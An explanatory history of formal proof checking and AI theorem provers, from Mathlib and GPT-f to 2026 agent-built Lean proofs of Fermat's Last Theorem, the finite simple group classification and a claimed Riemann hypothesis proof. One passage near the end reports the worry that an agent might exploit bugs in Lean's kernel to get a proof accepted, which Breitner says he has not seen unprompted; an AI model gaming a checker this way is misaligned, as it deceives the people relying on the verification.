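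Few people had the skills to use proof assistants, and mathematicians had little reason to learn them, because formally checking a theorem that everybody already believed brought little credit. Before Commelin agreed to check Scholze's proof, he worried that he might spend two years on it and then hear that people already knew it was true. He asked Scholze to vouch in public for the importance of the work, and Scholze did. Few people worked on Lean itself, either. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, its creator, Leonardo de Moura, and a student named Sebastian Ullrich were the only people who added code to it for several years after 2015.

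Weak automation left the routine steps to these few experts. A user generally has to cite each theorem by name, and Hales writes that much of the time spent on formal proofs goes on searching for theorems. He recorded about ten thousand of his own searches. The tools improved. Harrison wrote a tactic for "without loss of generality" arguments, and Jiang and colleagues describe Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which picks out relevant facts, sends the goal to general theorem provers and tries to rebuild their proof in Isabelle. These tools filled in small gaps, but people still had to plan the proof.

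### Mathlib and the economics of a shared library

Volunteers started Mathlib in 2017 as a single library for all of mathematics in Lean, in which contributors are expected to use the same definitions. By 2025 it held more than 200,000 theorems. Money and publicity helped it grow, especially after Scholze's challenge. In 2021 a donor gave $20 million for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University devoted to Lean, and in 2023 de Moura and Ullrich founded a nonprofit to develop Lean.

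The odd order project gives a rough idea of how much work a library can save. If 80% of a project is background, a second project that needs the same background has to write only the remaining fifth. Two projects rarely overlap so neatly, but one small case comes close. In *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) formalised a one-page proof from 2021 in about 270 lines. The formal version was slightly shorter than the original paper (a de Bruijn factor just below 1), which they credit to Sledgehammer and to a theory of sums of sets that they had already built for another theorem. The original paper's literature review lowers the factor a little, but the formal version also proves a step that the paper left out.

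A shared library also lets more people work at once. In late 2023 Terence Tao led a team that formalised the main result of his new 33-page paper in three weeks, before he and his co-authors had submitted it. At the 2008 rate of a week a page, 11 people working full time would also have taken three weeks. The project is therefore better evidence that many people could work in parallel than that each page took less work.

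Libraries need upkeep, though. After Flyspeck ended, Harrison changed how HOL Light's library defined limits, so Flyspeck's proofs needed updating. A bigger library also gives users more theorems to search through.

### What a checked proof guarantees

HOL Light's kernel is only a few hundred lines long, and researchers have formally verified it. The Flyspeck team also exported the main part of its proof and replayed it in a second system. After such checks, hardly anyone worries that the logic is wrong. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means.

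Somebody has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For the four-colour theorem, these make up about 230 of the 60,000 lines, and most of them are about the real numbers. The definitions must not count two regions that touch only at a corner as adjacent, or four colours wouldn't always be enough. A mistake that left no two regions adjacent would be harder to notice, because it would make the theorem trivially true, like the earlier statement about primes without `n ≤ p`.

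Hales and colleagues therefore made their statement as simple as they could. They avoided volume altogether and counted the centres of balls of radius 1 that lie within a distance *r* of a fixed point. The theorem is that for any arrangement of the balls there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, this number is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

As *r* grows, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first, which corresponds to the density of Kepler's pyramid. The team also proved familiar facts about the symbols in the statement, such as the usual formula for distance, as evidence that the definitions were the expected ones.

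In Flyspeck, Bauer and Nipkow's list of possible counterexamples was a theorem in Isabelle, while everything else was in HOL Light. The HOL Light proof assumes a hand translation of that theorem's statement. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. Mark Adams, who audited the proof, thought an auditor "must assume malicious intent", since a user under pressure might exploit a flaw on purpose.

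Sometimes the formal version has to differ from the intended one. Bernstein wanted to write about rearrangements of the numbers from 0 to n − 1, but functions in HOL Light are defined on an entire type, such as the whole numbers. On the advice of HOL Light's creator, he instead used rearrangements of all the whole numbers that leave everything from n upwards in place. The two versions are equivalent, but readers have to work that out.

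A formal proof also doesn't show that the published argument was correct. Flyspeck checked a rewritten proof, so Hales and colleagues don't claim that the 1998 one was free of errors. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) shows how much the printed and formal versions of a proof can differ. Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions has 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulas and perhaps 20 definitions in prose. The human-written part of the Lean version has about 1,362 declarations. Only the definitions behind the final statement have to match to confirm that Lean proved the right theorem, but vouching for the printed argument requires comparing the rest as well.

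## Neural networks that guide proof search, 2016 to 2025

From about 2016, researchers tried to reduce both the labour of writing formal proofs and the size of the search tree by training neural networks to rank the possible next steps. The networks learned this ranking from checked proofs rather than relying on hand-written rules. Any new proof that passed the checker could become another training example, so a program could keep learning after it had used up the proofs that people had written.

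### Choosing the right theorems

Premise selection means picking the few facts in a library that are most likely to help prove a given theorem, and passing only those to a prover. Tools like Sledgehammer already did this with simple statistics on hand-designed features, such as which symbols two statements share. With such tools, provers could prove about 40% of the theorems in two large libraries without human help, but a perfect choice of facts would have raised that to at least 56%.

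In *DeepMath* (2016), Alemi, Chollet and colleagues trained neural networks to choose facts from the library of the Mizar proof assistant that would help prove a given theorem. A network estimated the probability that a fact would help from the text of the theorem and the fact. The theorem prover E then received the 16 highest-ranked facts. If it failed, it received the top 32, and so on up to 1,024.

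When a neural network chose 16 facts for each theorem, E proved 30.5% of about 2,700 test theorems, compared with 24.6% when the older statistics chose them. With up to 1,024 facts, the gap was smaller, at 67.9% compared with 65.1%. These rates overstate how well both methods would do on theorems in general, because the test included only theorems that a prover had already proved. As with Vampire and Prover9, the two methods solved different problems, and one network and the older statistics together proved 74%.

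Training the networks on their own mistakes, the useless facts they had ranked highly, doubled the number of theorems that E could prove with 16 facts. E itself didn't change, but it had fewer branches to search at each step.

### GPT-f and the training loop

Polu and Sutskever (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-f in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. The model wrote the proof steps itself. It worked in Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is to substitute expressions for the variables in an earlier theorem so that the theorem's conclusion matches the goal.

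To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, one can use the theorem that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. The third thing doesn't appear in the goal, so the model has to come up with it. Choosing 4 + 1 leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5. In the Lean proof about even numbers, the user did this job by typing `use a + b`.

GPT-f started from about 38,000 theorems that people had proved in Metamath, with some three million steps. It then went through a loop:

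1. **Propose.** The model reads a goal and writes 32 candidate steps.
2. **Check.** Metamath's verifier throws out the illegal ones. Each legal step replaces the goal with smaller goals, or finishes it.
3. **Choose.** The program picks the next goal to work on. At first it picks the one reached by the steps that the model found most probable. Later it uses the model's estimate of whether a goal can be proved, called a value function.
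4. **Keep.** If the search succeeds, the steps of the proof join the training data. Every goal visited on the way also gets a label, "proved" or "not proved".
5. **Retrain.** The model trains on the larger collection, and the loop starts again.

An illegal step can't get into the training data, however high a probability the model gave it. The "not proved" labels are less reliable because the search may have stopped too early.

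GPT-f proved 56.2% of about 1,000 theorems that it hadn't trained on, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. Metamath's users also accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into their library because the proofs were shorter than the existing ones.

A search in the standard tests looked at no more than 128 goals and tried at most 4,096 steps. This is far fewer than a program like EQP tries, so the search can work only if the model's suggestions nearly always include the right step. If they include it 90% of the time, the search finds a 10-step proof with probability 0.9^10, or 35%, and a 20-step proof with probability 12%. At 95%, these probabilities rise to 60% and 36%, so a modest improvement in how the model ranks steps triples the success rate on the longer proof.

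### Learning, search and computing power

Polu and Sutskever ran ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time. The table shows the share of a second set of about 1,000 theorems that each version proved. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, trained only on formal proofs | 29.0% |
| 700 million parameters, same training | 31.6% |
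| The larger model, first trained on web pages, code and mathematical papers | 42.6% |
| The same after two rounds of the loop | 47.2% |
| The same with eight times as many attempts, each allowed twice as many goals | 56.5% |

The largest gain came from pretraining on ordinary text before training on formal proofs. As with SAT solvers and hardware, each factor's share of the improvement depends on the order in which the factors are counted. Pretraining added 11.0 points to the larger model and 5.8 to the smaller one.

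Nearly all of the loop's gain came from the value function. Retraining on new proofs without it raised the score by only 0.6 points. Searching longer, by doubling the number of goals per attempt, added only 0.1 points. Making more attempts helped more, but the gain from each doubling shrank from 4.4 points to 2.5.

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether retraining a model on the proofs it found was a better use of computing power than running more searches. They worked in Lean, where proofs are typically a tenth as long as in Metamath. With the same amount of computing, the loop of searching and retraining clearly beat searching with a fixed model. They also generated 5,600 inequalities of graded difficulty, without proofs. On the hardest grade, the loop proved 6 of 800, while the fixed model proved none, however many attempts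 it made.

The loop needs problems of suitable difficulty. A chess program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a prover learns nothing from failing at a theorem far beyond it. Polu and colleagues therefore collected statements of varied difficulty, which take much less work to formalise than proofs. They formalised 327 contest and textbook problems by hand, and the loop solved 100 of them. After nine rounds, over 90% of the training data came from the model's own searches.

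In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta found a still larger effect from retraining. They trained a model on randomly generated theorems and then tested it on 160 mathematical identities, such as cosh(3x) = 4cosh³(x) − 3cosh(x). Without further training, the model proved at most 36% of them. A version that kept retraining on its own successful proofs reached 91.3% with a similar number of attempts, and some of its proofs had more than 80 steps.

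In a smaller run, that system's model reached 78% when it learned only from the shortest proof of each goal, and 41% when it learned from every proof it had found. Removing the value function cut the 78% to 66%. The search also differed from a chess program's because the system had to prove every part of a goal that it split, as in SAINT's goal tree. It therefore multiplied the estimated chances of proving each part, so three parts with an 80% chance each would give the whole goal a 51% chance.

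The 91.3% needs a caveat because the model had practised on the test identities, though without seeing their proofs. On Metamath, retraining raised the score from 61.2% to 72.4% on theorems the model hadn't practised on, and from 65.4% to 81.2% on theorems it had.

More computing power alone improved results rather little on unfamiliar problems. On a test set of contest problems in Lean, Lample and colleagues at Meta scored 38.9% after about 230 days of Nvidia A100 time and 40.6% after about 1,620. Polu and colleagues had used about 2,000 A100 days to reach 36.6%. These figures exclude the 48 CPU cores that each of Meta's 200 proof-searching programs used to run Lean.

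Learning therefore looks like the most important ingredient, but its contribution can't be separated from the others. Without search there would have been no new proofs to learn from, and both search and retraining used a great deal of computing power.

### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) applied a trained model to a single subject, geometry. Its symbolic engine used fixed rules to derive everything that followed from the facts in a problem. An engine like this can't add the new points that many olympiad proofs need, so a language model supplied them. When the engine got stuck, the model suggested a point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine derived the new consequences. The two repeated these steps until the engine reached the conclusion.

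AlphaGeometry had few human proofs to learn from, so its developers generated their own. As Ju and Dong describe it, a program drew random figures, derived what it could from them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. This produced over 100 million training problems, according to Chen and Jiang. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students.

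The successor, AlphaGeometry 2, had ten times as much training data and an engine about a hundred times faster. It solved 83% of all the olympiad's geometry problems from a 25-year period, compared with 53% for the first version. That 53% is well below the first version's earlier score of 25 out of 30, probably in part because its formal language couldn't express some problems, such as those about moving points.

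Later work weakens the case that learning was essential here. Ju and Dong report that HAGeo also reached gold-medal level without a neural network for proposing points. It used hand-written rules that favour points with convenient properties, such as intersections, midpoints and reflections. The first AlphaGeometry had clearly beaten earlier hand-written rules, so the rules seem to have improved once people knew that choosing points was the bottleneck.

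### AlphaProof

AlphaProof ran GPT-f's loop in Lean at a much larger scale. It combined a language model with the algorithm of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the set-up as a game in which the position is the current goal and the facts proved so far, the moves are Lean tactics, and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

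A second model supplied the problems by translating about a million of them from ordinary language into Lean. It produced 80 million formal statements, or roughly 80 per problem, according to a press release on Nature Asia. Many of the translations must have been inaccurate, but that did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving any statement. In the contest, a wrong translation would have meant working on the wrong problem, so people translated the problems by hand.

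Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned full marks on four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds after receiving a formal translation of it. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

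Students have two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on others. During that time AlphaProof was still training. It generated variations of the contest problem, such as special cases, tried to prove them, and learned from the successes until it could solve the original. This test-time training got around the difficulty that Polu and colleagues had described, because the program now made its own easier problems to practise on. The announcement doesn't give the score without this training. It also doesn't give the number of machines, so we can't calculate how much computation the three days involved.

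Other groups soon trained provers on the results of Lean's checks of their proofs, often without a step-by-step search. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a model that writes a whole proof at once and gets its reward only after Lean has accepted or rejected it. The training used problems on which between 2 and 16 of 32 attempts had succeeded, because the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. Test-time training also spread, for example to Kimina-Prover, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes.

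### July 2025: gold medals without a proof checker

A year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, OpenAI gave the 2025 olympiad's problems to a general-purpose model that was still experimental. The model solved all but one of the six and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, and nobody translated the problems into Lean. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the olympiad certified DeepMind's score, while former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs.

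There had been good reasons to expect a formal system to get there first. DeepMind noted in its 2024 announcement that natural-language models can produce plausible but false steps, despite having vastly more training data. By the arithmetic above, even a small error rate per step ruins a long argument, and an argument in ordinary language has no kernel to catch the mistakes. The formal system also had the better record. DeepMind had tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems as well, but it described that experiment in one paragraph and reported no score. Before the 2025 contest, the Lemmata blog post *alphaproof and the imo* raised the possibility that AlphaProof would surprise people, because game-playing systems with the same kind of training had made moves that people found brilliantly creative.

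Neither lab published an ablation with its score, so any explanation of why the general models won is partly guesswork. One likely reason is that proofs in ordinary mathematical language have fewer steps that can go wrong, since one sentence can cover what takes several lines of Lean. Another is data. GPT-f had already gained more from training on ordinary text than from anything else in the table, and the general models were trained on far more of it. They also benefited from the labs' work on improving reasoning in other subjects.

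The comparison is limited because the two contests had different problems, and Jiang and colleagues warn against treating such results as interchangeable when systems differ in language, translation and computing budget. The 2025 proofs also needed human graders, which is manageable for six problems but would be a serious obstacle for a system that produces thousands of long proofs.

### Did the models only prune a fixed tree?

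In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, the mathematician Shurui Liu argues that the systems up to AlphaProof still had something in common with brute-force search. Each searched a narrow space that people had fixed in advance, and a program checked every candidate. The model pruned the search tree. Liu puts AlphaEvolve, in which a model proposes programs and a scoring function rates them, in the same group.

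This fits some of the systems very well. DeepMath ranked facts from an existing list, and some early provers chose from a limited set of tactics. It also fits geometry fairly well, given what HAGeo's hand-written rules could do.

The objection fits GPT-f less well. Polu and Sutskever built GPT-f because they thought the main weakness of automatic provers, compared with people, was that the provers couldn't come up with original terms. When GPT-f wrote 4 + 1, it wasn't choosing from a list, and it could have written infinitely many other things. All possible expressions do form a fixed space in the sense that a program could list them in order of length, but so does everything a mathematician could type into Lean, so in this form the objection would apply to people as well. Liu also grants that deciding what to try next is a form of intuition, and that it makes searches possible that brute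 force could never finish.

Polu and colleagues thought their model couldn't chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning, and that the intermediate results it generated were mostly shallow. By 2024, AlphaProof had moved some way past these limits. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who graded its answers, called one of its constructions non-obvious and "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

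The general models of 2025 had no tree of formal steps to prune, and no kernel checked their proofs. Liu places them in a new era, but says people can argue about where clever search ends and real intelligence begins.

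## AI agents in 2026: famous proofs formalised and open problems solved

The models that earned gold-medal scores in July 2025 spent a few hours on problems with known answers. In 2026 AI companies let stronger models work for days, often in large groups, on open questions and on famous proofs that nobody had managed to formalise. These models worked as agents. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary software that manages the information given to the model. The harness also runs Lean and other programs and returns the results, so an agent can write a proof, read the error messages and try again.

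### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a gap in it, and Wiles published a corrected 129-page version in 1995. It relies on so much earlier mathematics that people expected formalising it to take years. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to formalise the proof in Lean in 2024, and the plan for its first phase runs to 86 pages.

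Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, tried Claude on the same job. According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Peng then moved them to a platform designed by his group at Columbia University and described in DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The platform breaks a large theorem into small tasks and tracks which statements depend on which, so an agent can pick a useful task without remembering the whole project. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, so Lean has less to recompile, and attaches an English description to each theorem so that agents can find and reuse it.

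The successful run lasted from August 7 to August 17, according to *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. Dozens of agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Peng's only mathematical input was occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 460 per line of the finished proof.

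When a stranger emailed Buzzard about the proof, he took the sender for a crank, according to TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He later called the proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and said that others could build on work of this kind. But nobody had doubted the theorem, and TNW describes verification as "the easier half" compared with discovery.

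The platform may matter less with newer models. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. On a much smaller scale, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

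### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The classification is a complete list of them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen families built from finite number systems, and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10^53 elements. About 100 mathematicians worked on the proof that the list is complete, which fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In 1983 they announced that it was finished, but one gap remained until 2004 and took 1,221 pages to fill.

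Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, credits 31 people. One of the four main contributors was Bhavik Mehta, who once spent a week on a single lemma of Scholze's proof. People gave the agents an initial plan based on 139 papers and books, and the finished project lists 715. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

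Most of the errors found in the published proof were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions. Axiom counts 34 more noteworthy problems, about one for every 440 pages. The worst was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu, his argument needed a certain collection of groups to be closed, roughly meaning that the steps of the proof never lead outside it. This fails for a group called PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom's system and two of the field's experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, got around the problem with a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) concludes that the theorem is true even though Walter's proof was wrong.

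The table sets these projects beside the odd order theorem, which took Gonthier's team of 15 six years.

| Project | Finished | Calendar time | Pages of source text | Lines of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd order theorem, by people | 2012 | 6 years | about 250 | 150,000 |
| Odd order and three related theorems, by agents | August 2026 | about 6 months | 1,037 | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 11 days | 129, plus background | 13 million |
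| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026 | 24 days | about 15,000 | 43.1 million |

Gonthier's team needed about nine days a page, and Axiom's agents got through about 625 pages a day, so the agents were more than 5,000 times as fast in calendar time. This ratio overstates the agents' advantage, because Gonthier's team had to build most of its own libraries, while Axiom started from Mathlib. By September, at least two groups had also reported Lean proofs of the odd order theorem, an early part of the classification. One proof was by Yawara Ishida, according to *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), and the other was by a team at Tsinghua University that published *FormaTheoria* (2026).

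The Tsinghua project makes a fairer comparison because it includes the same theorem. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the project ran from January 22 to August 2 and proved the odd order theorem and three further theorems that build on it. This is about 11 times as fast as Gonthier's team, and more if we count only the odd order theorem. The agents worked from the original books and papers, recorded failed approaches to avoid repeating them, and handed doubtful points to people. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast as running them one after another, but adding agents had limits because some results depended on earlier ones, in one case through a chain of 458 steps.

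The agents' proofs are also long relative to their source texts. Gonthier's team wrote about 600 lines per page of source text, libraries included, and Axiom's agents wrote nearly 2,900. *Axiom's The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a later effort to produce something more reusable. In November the company released a library that covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry and links its definitions and theorems to the original text. The library has 16 million lines, which is still more than 2,100 per page of the original.

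### Open problems, January to August

The first new results of 2026 were modest. In January OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved several of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Harmonic's Aristotle system wrote the proofs in Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* calls these problems low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397, had already appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the olympiad. Others were open, but known methods were enough to solve them.

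In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a more important conjecture by Erdős, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a well-chosen grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows more slowly than n^1.01, n^1.001 or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than one such power, using number systems from a part of algebra that seems to have little to do with points in a plane. Nine mathematicians checked and explained the argument, and many of their colleagues think it deserves to be published in a top journal. Days later Anthropic reported that its model had found a slightly weaker disproof.

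In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, disproved the Jacobian conjecture with Claude. The conjecture was that if polynomial formulas send each point in space to another point and change all small volumes by the same nonzero factor, they never send two different points to the same place. Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions. The counterexample shows how much easier checking can be than finding, because to check it one only has to compute the factor and put in two points that end up in the same place. Other people had verified it in Isabelle within a day. The two-dimensional case, which experts care about most, is still open.

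The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the distribution of primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros by 2026, and in August Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, a member of staff who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at proving the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it coordinated about 60 further agents for a day and a half while he sent messages such as "keep going".

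Of those 60 agents, two developed the key ideas and 13 contributed to them. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. The agents ran thousands of numerical tests on known zeros and searched 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result. The argument combines a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The two sessions that found this new theorem took 31 million output tokens, about a two-hundredth of what the Fermat run used to formalise a known theorem whose background Mathlib lacked.

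*Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a second proof of the result by Lamzouri from September and a paper by Knausgård from October that raised the figure to 67.35%. Anthropic wrote in August that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

### Navier–Stokes, with and without a force

One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8 OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. A large swarm of agents produced the proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean.

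Whether this counts as the prize problem depends on the official description, which Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute. Proving any one of its four statements is enough. Two are that smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats periodically. The other two are that solutions can break down in each of these settings, and they allow an outside force if it is smooth and fades quickly enough. A blowup proof with a suitable force can therefore satisfy the official wording. However, mathematicians mostly care about the case without a force, and Liu notes that they expected the forced version to be much easier.

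The announcement also led to a dispute over credit. Hours before it, Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had posted about his own progress with Alpöge and his dealings with OpenAI. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), his work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster had Lean proofs for three results and was holding back a fourth until its verification finished. Critics also questioned whether OpenAI's Lean statement matched the theorem as described in words.

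On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of blowup without any force, written with a lot of help from AI and accompanied by about 600,000 lines of Lean. They had not yet released the numerical part. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this would have been huge news if Alpöge hadn't announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

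### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge's announcement consisted of a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files. In the note, which Yates (2026) quotes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, he wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof, "working with Claude". The archive also contains a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions.

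Alpöge did not post an ordinary paper because, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), he hadn't yet mastered all of the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous document that nobody could read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also summarises a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's work, which took months of repeated attempts with expert guidance, with a set of OpenAI results from October that mostly came from single prompts.

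The outline of the proof is not hard to follow. The primes thin out in a regular way on average, and the zeros of the zeta function determine how far they stray from that average. In a suitably weighted count of the primes up to x, a zero whose real part is β causes an error of about x^β. The Riemann hypothesis is that β is always ½, which keeps the errors close to √x. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

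1. For every small number ε, the proof combines errors of this kind and shows that the total stays below x^(½ + 9ε) throughout long stretches of numbers, such as 10,000 to a million. There are such stretches arbitrarily far out.
2. If some zero had a real part above ½, it would push the total over that limit once ε was small enough. So no such zero exists.
3. The zeros come in mirror images on either side of the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

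Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. It uses several large theories from modern number theory, along with chains of about √x steps, each carrying one highly symmetric function to another. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving the counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for number systems built from polynomials.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the archive. Volunteers put the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, working from an inert copy so that malicious code in the archive could not interfere.

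Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. Breitner had only just finished one of them when the Riemann proof appeared. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and people used them to find several in Lean's kernel and other checkers. This raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner has seen no agent do so unless somebody asked it to.

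On the day of the announcement, J. L. Nielsen wrote a manuscript arguing that the proof was invalid because some of the objects in the Lean code met their definitions trivially. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) audits the archive and takes up this objection. Even if Nielsen is right about those definitions, that doesn't make the proof invalid. A definition that requires less than its name suggests weakens a lemma about it, and the kernel would reject any later step that needed more than the lemma provides. The definitions in the final statement come from Mathlib.

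Checking the proof was easier than understanding it. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that compiling the archive took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, and that only one of its files contained any comments. The final argument needs only 6.6% of the archive. The rest develops background material, including established theories that were missing from Mathlib. Volunteers who tried to shorten the proof by deleting unused code could remove only about 8%, and what remained didn't compile.

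On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the short version on his university's computers, and six kernels accepted it (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). An ordinary machine can compile it in an hour or two. Jay estimates that it would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, at the ratio of pages to lines in Alpöge's archive.

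Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for human readers, with help from several AI models. The 265-page second draft, from November 22, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions in classical language. It doesn't prove any of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

Within a day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, according to Torres. Humans had written the draft for human readers, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

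### How often the agents succeed, and who checks them

Famous successes don't show how many problems the agents failed to solve. A few groups published the number of attempts, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* collects these figures. Aletheia is a research agent from Google DeepMind. First Proof was a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians took from their own current research.

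| Attempt | Problems tried | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia on open Erdős problems, February | 700 | 4 solved without help |
| Aletheia on First Proof, February | 10 | 6 accepted by most assessors |
| OpenAI's internal model on First Proof, February | 10 | about 5 judged correct |
| OpenAI's internal model on open problems, October | about 4,000 | 372 families of results |

The rates range from under 1% to 60%, mostly because the problems differ. The lemmas were steps in work that mathematicians expected to finish, while the Erdős problems had stayed open for years.

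The October figure comes from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts with no human authors. The success rate was about 9% if each family solves one problem, or about 18% if each manuscript does. Either would be remarkable for open problems, but about half of the manuscripts were unverified when published. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three for a sign error and revised fourteen others. At least 17 of the 722 (2.4%) therefore needed changes, and the true number may be higher because few people could have read many of the manuscripts by then.

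Liu and his colleagues checked eleven of the manuscripts more closely with OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. They found mistakes in all eleven that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. If these had been a random sample, at least three quarters of the 722 would very likely contain a mistake. But a mistake can be anything from a wrong sign to a broken argument, so a theorem may still be true even if its manuscript contains one. The careful human proof of the classification also had errors, and nearly all of its theorems survived. Liu helped to build OSVerify, so he has an interest in showing that it works.

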